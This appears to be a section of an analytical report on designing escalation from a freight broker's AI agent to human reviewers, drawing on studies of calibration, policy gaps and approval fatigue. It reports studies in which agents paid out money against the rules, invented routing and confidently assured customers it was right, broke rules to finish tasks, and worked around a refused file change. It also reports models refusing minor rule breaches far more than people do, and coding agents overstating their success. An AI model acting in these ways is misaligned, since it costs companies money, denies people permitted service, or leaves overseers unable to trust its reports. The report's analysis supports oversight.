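With a 5% error rate, each escalation in the example costs $6, and the threshold falls from 90% to 85%.

| Cases sent to people | Cost per day, flawless reviewers | Cost per day, reviewers wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 100 unusual | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| 100 unusual and 200 harder | $1,760 | $2,360 |
| All 1,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |

Escalating the unusual cases is still the best choice, but sending the harder ones as well now removes nearly all of the saving. As errors become more expensive, r/w shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards its ceiling of 1 − e, the reviewers' own accuracy. An agent that is right in 98% of routine cases should therefore keep them, however much a mistake costs, if the reviewers are right in only 95%. Reviewing all 700 routine cases would increase mistakes from 14 to 35.

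Using a single error rate for reviewers is a simplification, because unusual cases are probably hard for people too, and a reviewer can't settle a case if nobody at the carrier knows where the driver is. But the agent does so badly on unusual cases that escalating them would still be worthwhile if reviewers got up to 20% of them wrong.

The idea is much older than language models. Chow's reject option, from 1970, lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces two lines of research back to it. One is selective prediction, which studies how the error rate falls as a system answers fewer cases. In the example, the agent's error rate is 6% if it handles all 1,000 cases, 3.3% if it handles 900 and 2% if it handles 700. The other is learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces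 Chow's fixed penalty with the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, as the 85% threshold does.

Learning to defer usually means training the model and the hand-over rule together, so that the model improves where people are weak. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common ways of doing this from confidence scores can miss the best solution even with unlimited data. A broker that rents its model from a large developer generally can't retrain it this way, so it has to apply a threshold to the model's output instead.

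### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The formula uses p, which nobody can observe for a single phone call, so the agent or another program has to estimate it. The estimates are calibrated if they match the results, so that nine in ten of the cases rated 90% safe turn out right.

If the agent estimates that the unusual cases are 92% safe when they are really 70% safe, every case clears the 90% threshold. The agent acts on all 1,000, and the broker pays $2,400 a day, the same as with no escalation rule. If the agent is underconfident and thinks the harder cases are only 80% safe, it escalates 300, which costs $1,760 a day with flawless reviewers. Overconfidence therefore costs $800 a day more than the best arrangement, and underconfidence only $160 more. Underconfidence costs much more when reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong in 5% of cases, it adds $560 a day, and overconfidence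 adds $600.

Calibration isn't enough on its own either. An agent that is right in 94% of cases and reports 94% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but it never escalates anything. Its confidence also has to be higher for right actions than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

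Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair if the broker has enough checked cases. If the agent was right in only 88% of the cases it rated at 95%, the software can treat 95% as 88% and escalate. Poor separation is harder to fix. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied a standard correction of this sort to a coding agent's forecasts of its own success, and the average gap between forecast and result fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But this kind of correction leaves the cases in the same order, and the AUROC before it was 0.58, so the agent still could barely tell its successes from its failures.

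The checked cases also have to include some the agent would have handled alone. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. An agent that is wrongly 92% confident on the unusual cases therefore acts on all of them, gets no feedback and keeps the wrong estimate. The paper's method avoids this by starting with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at each confidence level and raising it only as reviews come in. A broker could treat a new kind of case the same way. It takes 29 correct answers in a row to be 95% sure that the agent's accuracy is above 90%. An agent with a true accuracy of 75% would get ten in a row right about one time in 18. The paper's method also lowers the threshold for acting alone when cases are waiting for a reviewer, since each escalation then delays others.

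### How language models decide when to escalate

A broker could skip the arithmetic and let the model decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this approach on records of real human decisions, using eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a side test.

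Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a hint from a simple statistical model, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. The hint indicated roughly how likely the model was to be right, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line and took the point where the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold.

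These thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size and family didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above that of the larger GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3.5-9B's was 25 points below that of the larger Qwen3.5-397B. The models hadn't been told any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But in the freight example, a threshold of 53% would let the agent act on every case, and one above 100% would send most of the day's work to staff.

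The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Out of 304 combinations of model and condition, 201 (66%) showed overconfidence. Averages could hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, against a true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. The inference assumes that a model's own estimate affects escalation exactly as a figure in the prompt does, which may not be true.

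Next they told two of the models that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of an escalation, so a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. They scored how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
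| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B gained almost nothing from being given the costs alone or from more reasoning alone, but it improved when it had both. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was on the wrong side of the threshold.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, did far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including on the film task, which the training had left out.

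That result depends on the hint. Without it, the score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four, where the choice is sensitive to the exact accuracy. The model still did the sum correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training taught it a comparison that one line of ordinary code can make without error. It did not help the broker get a reliable accuracy figure for each kind of case, which is the difficult part. It makes more sense to calculate that figure from past cases and have the software around the model apply the threshold.

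None of the tasks involved logistics, and each was a choice between two options. When a dispatcher reports that four of six pallets left, the agent has more than two possible actions. The thresholds are also specific to the models tested, several of which are now well behind the best. The finding most likely to carry over is that a broker can't predict a model's escalation behavior from its size or maker and has to measure it.

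### How well newer models judge themselves

Coding agents in early 2026 were badly overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them to review the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded in 35% of cases. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving a number reduced the overconfidence. With two of the models, it also seemed to lower confidence more for failed work than for good work, though the samples were too small to be sure. A freight operator might similarly ask its agent why a pickup record could be wrong before the agent enters it.

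There are signs that calibration has improved since then. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June overstated their accuracy, some by almost 30 points. The leading models from July were close to calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.1 points.

That was one narrow image task, and good calibration on one job doesn't seem to carry over to the next. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked the later GPT-6 Sol to find errors in 9,852 pieces of text. Its confidence was 16 points higher than its accuracy. It was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, and a rule that sent a person only the decisions below 90% would have missed 69% of its errors. Across the five decision models they also tested, which return only a label and a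 probability, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model 15%. A broker should therefore calibrate on its own calls, since a developer's published figures come from other work.

Two models can also state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 97% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 84%. If the broker changes models, it has to measure accuracy again before reusing an old threshold.

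A broker could have a second model compare each proposed entry with the call transcript instead of asking the agent how sure it is. The nearest test in Liu and colleagues' study asked models to spot claims that a source text doesn't support. Two models got the same overall score but made different kinds of errors. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the supported ones. A small decision model, listed as pplx, missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. If these rates held for the missed-pickup agent's 940 right and 60 wrong actions, a broker with flawless reviewers would pay about $1,450 a day with GPT-6 Sol as the checker and $1,040 with the small model. Both totals are lower than the $1,600 from escalating all the unusual cases, because a checker can pick out individual mistakes within each group.

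The rates would probably be worse in practice. A transcript check catches an agent that misread what the dispatcher said, but it misses the error if the dispatcher looked up the wrong shipment, because the false record matches the transcript.

### Jobs with several steps

In the missed-pickup job, the agent must at least identify the shipment with the dispatcher, understand the answer and choose the action. Suppose it gets each of these three steps right 96% of the time, and the job succeeds only if all three are right. If the errors are independent, the job succeeds in about 88% of cases, which is below the 90% threshold. If the errors always occur together, for instance because a misheard shipment number makes every later step wrong, the job succeeds in 96% of cases and the agent should act. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that perfectly calibrated confidence at each step doesn't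 give calibrated confidence for the whole job. The broker should measure accuracy on finished cases instead of multiplying the accuracy of each step.

An agent can also go from underconfident to overconfident during a job. Lin and colleagues had an older open model answer 300 questions by searching documents, and asked it at every step how likely it was to succeed. It was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth, though few runs lasted that long. A single correction fitted to all the steps made the model's average calibration look excellent but barely changed the overconfidence at late steps.

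Long jobs are harder still. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on research questions that often took dozens of searches. Confidence at the end separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through no measure exceeded 0.60. They suggest that agents often switch lines of search, so early confidence concerns a line the agent later drops. Restarting runs that finished with low confidence worked better than intervening partway.

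For a short task such as a phone call about a pickup, the natural place to check is after the call ends and before the agent writes anything to the TMS. By then the agent has all the information it will get, and staff have nothing to undo. An agent that pursues a damage claim through twenty emails over a month can't wait until the end, because it may make a commitment in the fifth email. It is safer to check before each commitment than to rely on a drop in the agent's confidence along the way. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, by about as much in the successes as in the failures.

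Researchers are working on better signals. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from features of the whole run instead of one final score. *TRACER* (2026) assumes failures come from a few critical moments, which an average over the whole conversation would hide. It predicted failures better than ordinary confidence measures in simulated customer-service conversations, which are closer to freight calls than programming is. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats escalation as a decision the agent faces repeatedly while it works, although its agent hands over to a stronger model, not a person.

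An unsure agent can often ask the dispatcher another question, which costs less than sending the case to a reviewer. Suppose that reading back the shipment number and the pallet count costs ten cents in call time and raises the agent's chance of being right on an unusual case from 70% to 92%. Acting then costs $3.30 on average, including the question, and the agent no longer needs to escalate. Lin and colleagues argue for this reason that a system should estimate how much each possible intervention would help, rather than set a threshold on the risk of failure.

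### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger escalates a case based on a fact that ordinary software can check, however confident the agent is. Each kind of fixed trigger has its own failure modes, as does relying on the agent's confidence.

| Trigger | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Freight worth over $50,000 | Cheap mistakes stay below the limit, and easy cases above it go to staff |
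| Customer | Any shipment for five named accounts | The list goes out of date |
| Missing data | No pickup time after the call | The field is filled in, but wrongly |
| Repeated failure | Two calls without a clear answer | It fires late, after the agent has used up time |
| Confidence | Estimated p below 90% | The agent is sure and wrong, or doesn't know a rule that applies |

Triggers based on amount or customer apply the cost rule with a larger w, the cost of a mistake. If a mistake on one account costs $400, the threshold is 99% with flawless reviewers, and all of that customer's cases should go to a person. If reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases, the threshold drops to 94%, and the routine cases should stay with the agent. A blanket rule for important customers can therefore make their service worse. These triggers also do not account for the agent's reliability, so they treat a difficult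 decision about a low-value load the same as an easy one.

Missing data needs its own trigger because agents have tended to guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of a set of programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. The best models had improved a great deal by early December 2026, when Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder solving 80% of the combined tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solving 77%, against 38% for Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 32%. The benchmark also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while a freight agent gets one. A check for an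 empty field takes little effort to add and works the same with every model.

The check can't verify that a field is accurate. If the agent guesses a plausible pickup time, the trigger won't fire. Requiring the agent to enter the dispatcher's words next to the time helps, because software can then at least confirm that the time appears in the transcript.

Even a crude fixed trigger, which doesn't require the agent to report its confidence, can capture much of the possible saving. Suppose the software escalates every call whose answer is neither a clear yes nor a clear "not ready", and that this catches 80 of the 100 unusual cases along with 50 routine ones. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the daily cost is $1,920. That is $480 less than if the agent acted on every case, or 60% of the saving from escalating all the unusual cases and no routine ones.

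Most brokers will want both kinds of trigger and will have to decide how to combine them. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), the model's signals can prompt a handover to a person, but fixed rules based on counters and the state of the conversation determine whether it happens. This keeps a single angry word from sending a customer to the queue. In freight, the same design would let a rule block a handover that the agent had good reason to request, which could be expensive with a truck already on its way. It is safer to let either kind of trigger escalate a case on its own.

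The drawback of using several triggers is that their needless escalations add up. To find which trigger causes the most, the software can record which trigger sent each case and what the agent would have done. If the agent's proposed action was right in more than 90% of the cases a trigger sent, and mistakes in those cases cost no more than usual, the trigger costs more than it saves.

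## Handling cases the written rules did not foresee

A confidence threshold can catch cases where the agent is unsure how to apply a company's rules, but not cases where the rule itself is wrong and the agent is sure of it. Suppose a carrier stops taking same-day pickup requests at 3 p.m., and a customer's freight is ready at 3:01 while the carrier's truck is still at the building next door. Under the rule, the agent books the pickup for the next day. It has read the rule correctly, so it can be 99% confident, clear the threshold and delay the freight by a day without asking a person.

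A delivery address 200 yards outside a service radius raises the same problem, as does a return that the carrier damaged. Many warehouses accept returns only in original condition, so that customers can't return things they have broken. If the carrier crushed the carton during delivery, the rule makes the customer pay for the carrier's mistake.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, call this a policy gap, meaning that the written policy and the organisation's real requirements disagree about at least one action in one situation. They distinguish it from an execution failure, in which the agent breaks or misreads a sound rule. A better model should have fewer execution failures, but it may follow a bad rule more faithfully. Calibration doesn't help either if staff mark past cases against the rulebook, because they will score the booking for tomorrow as correct and the agent's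 record will look perfect.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, sorts the gaps in customer-service policies into five kinds, all of which have equivalents in freight.

| Kind of gap | Freight or warehouse example |
|---|---|
| No rule for the situation | The rules cover late freight and lost freight, but the carrier took this load to the wrong terminal |
| No rule for an edge case | The agent records a pickup if the carrier has the freight and rebooks if it doesn't, but the driver took four of six pallets |
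| Conflicting clauses | The agent must rebook every missed pickup by 5 p.m. and must get the customer's consent first, but the customer's office closed at 4 |
| Undefined condition | Freight must be "ready" by 3 p.m., and nobody has said whether unlabelled pallets count |
| Unclear combination | Staff may change an address and may waive a redelivery charge, but the rules don't say whether they may do both for one load |

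### How strictly older models applied rules

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026; first released in 2025) compared people with language models on such cases. The study used ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a request that broke it, and varied the request over six levels of severity. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered all ten scenarios, each at a randomly drawn level. In one, a pizza chain delivers only within ten miles, and a customer farther away promises a good tip. 59.6% of participants accepted the order when the customer was 0.01 miles over the limit, and 90.6% refused it at 15 miles over. In another, a company takes back shirts only in their original condition, and 72.7% accepted a return from a customer whose shirt had arrived torn.

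The researchers gave the same scenarios to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models refused most requests almost uniformly, however small the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to make the models' decisions more like people's. Telling the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. When GPT-4o was told to weigh consequences, it still wouldn't buy flour for a friend's cake at one cent over the friend's $10 limit, because the friend might be upset. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning steps before the answer, helped slightly. Fine-tuning on the participants' answers worked much better. The table shows the average difference,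 in percentage points, between people's refusal rate and the model's.

| Method | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers | GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with explanations | GPT-4o | 42.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 21.9 |

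GPT-4o improved far more when trained on explained answers than on bare ones, although it received only 50 explained answers per scenario, compared with 303 bare ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with bare answers, so the claim that a model needs people's reasons holds for only one of the two models. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, leaving four scenarios for bare answers and five for explanations. The finding that the training carried over to unfamiliar scenarios is more robust. On those scenarios, the models trained with explanations had gaps of 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini.

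A broker might prefer to change only the prompt. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, told GPT-4o to identify the purpose of a request, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of following and breaking it. The model matched the expected decision in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 for a plain question and 15 for chain-of-thought prompting. This is weak evidence, because the margin over the plain question is only three scenarios and Khan chose the expected answers. The distinction between hard and soft rules is still useful, but the broker should label the rules itself so that the model doesn't have to guess. For example, it would label the legal limit on a driver's hours as hard and a preferred delivery window as soft.

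A decision that matches the participants' choices can still be wrong. The participants had nothing at stake, and 83.3% of them said they would run a red light to help someone who had fainted. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely.

### Newer agents can be too lax

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Two tests from November 2026 found the opposite fault.

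*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-support agents that AI systems had built from company documents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some simulated customers politely asked for money they weren't owed, for example by asking the agent to skip the usual steps. Roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the rule against it. Most of the few that refused had to work through a checklist of conditions before paying. By contrast, none of the agents paid when a message contained a fake system command demanding a $500 credit.

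Devanathan and colleagues also deleted the clause that named the team responsible for one type of request. The agent should then have left the field alone or passed the case to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed all of these cases. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and assured the customer that the right people had them. A freight agent with no rule for a partly loaded shipment might similarly find and apply last year's rule.

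*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they couldn't finish without breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the software also pressed them to keep going until the job was done. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the figures were 4.7% and 8.5%. The models had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. They most often broke it by using an emergency option whose conditions the case didn't meet. When the rule was in a document and the models were pressed to finish, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

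The test setup probably matters at least as much as the model's age, so these results don't show that models have become laxer since 2025. DiSorbo and colleagues put the rule in the question and asked for a yes or no, while the later tests gave agents a job to finish and often left the rule in a document. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* also had no way to ask anyone for permission. A broker can't assume that its agent will err on the strict side, and should test it both on requests it should refuse and on ones where a sensible clerk would bend the rule.

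### Telling a policy gap from a broken tool

When an agent gets stuck, the cause determines who can help. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of failure across 12 parts of an agent system, such as its goal, memory, plan, tools and connections to outside systems. It matches types of failure to a recovery procedure with three parts: an immediate fix, a decision on whether to continue, and a repair of any damage. If a tool call fails, the agent waits and tries again, then carries on if a retry works or passes the case to a person if the retries fail. If the goal is ambiguous, the agent asks the user what they meant and drops its current attempt.

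SHIELDA's classification has no entry for a rule that is clear but wrong. The nearest entries are ambiguous goals, conflicting goals and knowledge conflicts, in which two credible sources disagree. A broker that uses the classification has to add an entry for policy gaps.

| What happened | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The TMS doesn't respond | Broken tool | Retry, then call IT support |
| The dispatcher and the carrier's website give different pickup times | Knowledge conflict | Check the terminal scans, then ask a reviewer |
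| The agent rebooked freight that the dispatcher said had left | Execution failure | Correct the booking and fix the agent |
| The software blocked a price above the agent's limit | Authority limit | Send to a reviewer without retrying |
| The freight was ready at 3:01 with the truck next door | Policy gap | Send to whoever is responsible for the rule |

In doubtful cases, the fault is in the rule if a careful clerk with working tools, accurate records and the same rulebook would have produced the same bad result.

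Authority limits need their own row because an agent can mistake a refusal for a fault and look for a way round it. In SHIELDA's only case study, a coding agent tried to change a protected file, but the hosting site, GitHub, refused, and retrying couldn't help. The recovery process traced the refusal to the agent's plan and told it to leave such files alone, and the agent found another way to do the job. The workaround was harmless in that case, but an agent that isn't allowed to pay $260 might make two payments of $130 instead. The booking software should therefore mark refusals differently from faults, and a refusal should end the attempt.

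### Who decides when a rule doesn't fit

Passing these cases to any available reviewer would give inconsistent results. At 0.01 miles over the limit, about 60% of participants accepted the pizza order and 40% refused it. Two participants picked at random would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.596 × 0.404) about that order and 40% of the time about the torn shirt. Reviewers at one company share training and would probably differ less, but a customer's outcome would still depend partly on who opened the case.

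Asking more models doesn't settle an unclear rule, because averaging their opinions can't reveal what the company wants if nobody there has decided. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios around unclear clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused". Four models all chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. Some of that disagreement is inconsistency within each model, since repeated runs of a single model agreed only 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. But two people who judged which outcomes the policy allowed in ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially.

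Each rule needs a named policy owner who can say what the rule is for and has the authority to change it. The operations manager might own the service radius, and the head of customer service the returns policy. Each owner needs a deputy for holidays and night shifts. Outside companies set some rules. Only the carrier can waive its 3 p.m. cut-off, for example, so the broker's policy owner decides whether the agent should call to ask for a waiver.

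Unforeseen cases also need a separate route to that person. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to act gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, and the software opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. A broker could add the category "the rule does not fit" and let reviewers use it too. Counting these cases by rule would show which rules most often fail to fit.

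Some agents in *Context2Agent Bench* invented answers, which suggests that a broker shouldn't rely on the agent to notice a gap in the rules. Ordinary software can flag near misses, such as any refusal within 15 minutes of a cut-off or a mile of a radius limit, and any return that the carrier reported as damaged on the outbound trip. If a wrong refusal costs as much as the other mistakes in the example, the flag saves money when people overturn more than one in ten flagged refusals.

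Because the policy owner may not answer before the truck leaves, a reviewer can choose how to handle the current shipment, within a spending limit, and leave the policy owner to decide later how similar shipments should be handled.

### From a ruling to a rule

Sending 20 near misses a day to a reviewer costs $80 a day until a rule covers them. A new rule would let the agent handle most of them at almost no cost. But a decision about one shipment is a poor rule on its own. "Approved at 3:01" could mean that everyone gets a minute's grace, that the time doesn't matter if the truck is close, or that this customer gets special treatment. The record should therefore include the reason as well as the facts and the decision. If the reason was that the truck hadn't left the area, the new rule should depend on the truck's location, not the time.

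Choi and colleagues measured how much reasons help, using simulated airline and shop tasks in which the written policy differed from the real requirement. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 66% of the original airline tasks but in only 1% of the added tasks that depended on a policy gap. Task selection explains part of the difference, because the researchers looked for gaps in tasks that leading models had consistently failed. After each task, the system received feedback and a second model revised the agent's notes on the rules.

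| Feedback | Success on gap tasks | Four successes out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation of what should have happened | 74% | 48% |
| A clarification of the rule, written by a person | 90% | 87% |

The explained feedback closed 82% of the gap between no feedback and the written clarification. The clarification was still far more consistent, which is a good reason for the policy owner to write the new rule personally. The feedback in this design also comes from a trusted tester before the agent goes into service, and a tester is a more reliable source than a reviewer hurrying at the end of the day.

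As written, the airline's insurance covered cancellations for health or weather, but the real policy also covered other unforeseen events. After a correction, the agent revised its notes and handled several similar cases properly. It then approved a claim from a customer who had chosen to cancel. A live agent could have paid many such claims before anyone noticed. A further revision separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

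The broker should therefore test a proposed rule before the agent uses it. Choi and colleagues test each correction on three "sister tasks": a simpler version of the case, one with a different customer, and one with added complications. All three require the new treatment, so they can't show whether a rule is too broad. The airline error showed up on a separate task. The broker should add cases that the agent must still refuse, such as freight that is ready at 3:01 when the truck is 40 miles away. The broker can then run the rule on last month's shipments and have the policy owner read every decision that changes.

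The wording needs checking too. Cao asks four questions of each clause: whether it covers the situation, how it applies to edge cases, whether it works with the other clauses, and whether it relies on an unstated assumption. Without this step, rulings can contradict each other. In one set of airline rules, customers with the cheapest tickets could upgrade, and customers with better tickets could change flights, but the rules didn't specify whether someone could upgrade in order to change flights. The test's maintainers fixed two tasks separately, allowing this in one and forbidding it in the other. Cao argues that one sentence in the policy would have settled both.

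Once the policy owner approves a rule, the software should enforce as much of it as possible. Cao found two gaps in an online shop's written policy, but the order system blocked the disputed actions, so neither gap affected any result. Any rule the new one replaces must be removed at the same time. In the airline part of *Context2Agent Bench*, agents that had every rule they needed resolved about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated.

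### Strict or flexible agents

A strict agent is predictable, so carriers and customers can plan around it, and it is harder to persuade to make exceptions. Its mistakes are also easier to find, because customers who are wrongly refused often complain, while those who get an undeserved refund have no reason to mention it. Flexibility can also reward the wrong people. In *DRIP-R*, simulated customers with anxious or outgoing personalities got slightly better outcomes than agreeable ones, though the effect was very small. Concessions also tend to become the new standard, since some shippers who learn that 3:10 is acceptable will start to plan for it.

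The argument for flexibility is that small breaches are common in freight and refusing them all is expensive. A shipper whose load waits overnight because of a one-minute breach may use another broker next time. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest being strict when a decision has serious legal consequences or affects later processes, and flexible when the person making the request bears the result. By that standard, a broker should be strict about carrier safety checks but can be flexible about a delivery window.

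A company can make exceptions without giving the agent discretion. The agent can apply the rule or flag the case, while people grant waivers and policy owners turn the common ones into rules. A polite caller then has to persuade a person, rather than the agent, before the company gives up any money. This arrangement fails when nobody responds to a flagged case in time, which is likely at night. For soft rules, the policy owner could approve a small allowance in advance and set it as the agent's authority limit, such as $25 a shipment and $500 a day.

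## Designing what the reviewer sees and decides

The cost calculations so far assumed that reviewers decide wrongly in either 0% or 5% of their cases. Those rates are plausible for someone who spends eight minutes on a shipment and knows what to look for, but far too low for someone reading the two-hundredth request of the day above an "approve" button. How many mistakes reviewers catch depends heavily on how often the software sends them requests and what it shows them.

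### When people approve everything

The largest test of asking people for frequent approval comes from software development. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes programs and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask permission before most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

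The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier, a separate model that checks each command and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also showed approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

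The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks together would have raised the number of commands stopped only slightly, from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain a change to the product. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives less favorable figures for the classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live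 systems.

Nobody has repeated the experiment with freight clerks. But if the broker put an approval gate in front of all 1,000 daily actions and its reviewers caught mistakes at the 13.6% rate, they would stop about 8 of the 60 wrong actions and save about $330 a day. At the example's staff costs, the gate would pay for itself only if each approval took less than 40 seconds. In that time a reviewer can read the agent's entry but do little to check it. A wrong pickup record also looks much more ordinary than a dangerous command.

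The 13.6% figure depends on the conditions of review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had good reason to stay attentive, because they saw plain descriptions of each action, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds.

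In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and people reviewed the other ten. That group blocked 53.9%, so reviewing fewer requests didn't improve decisions, at least in such a short session. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the requests they received, and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group. A supervisor who sets every authority limit to "ask me" still has to make the decisions later, at a busier time of day.

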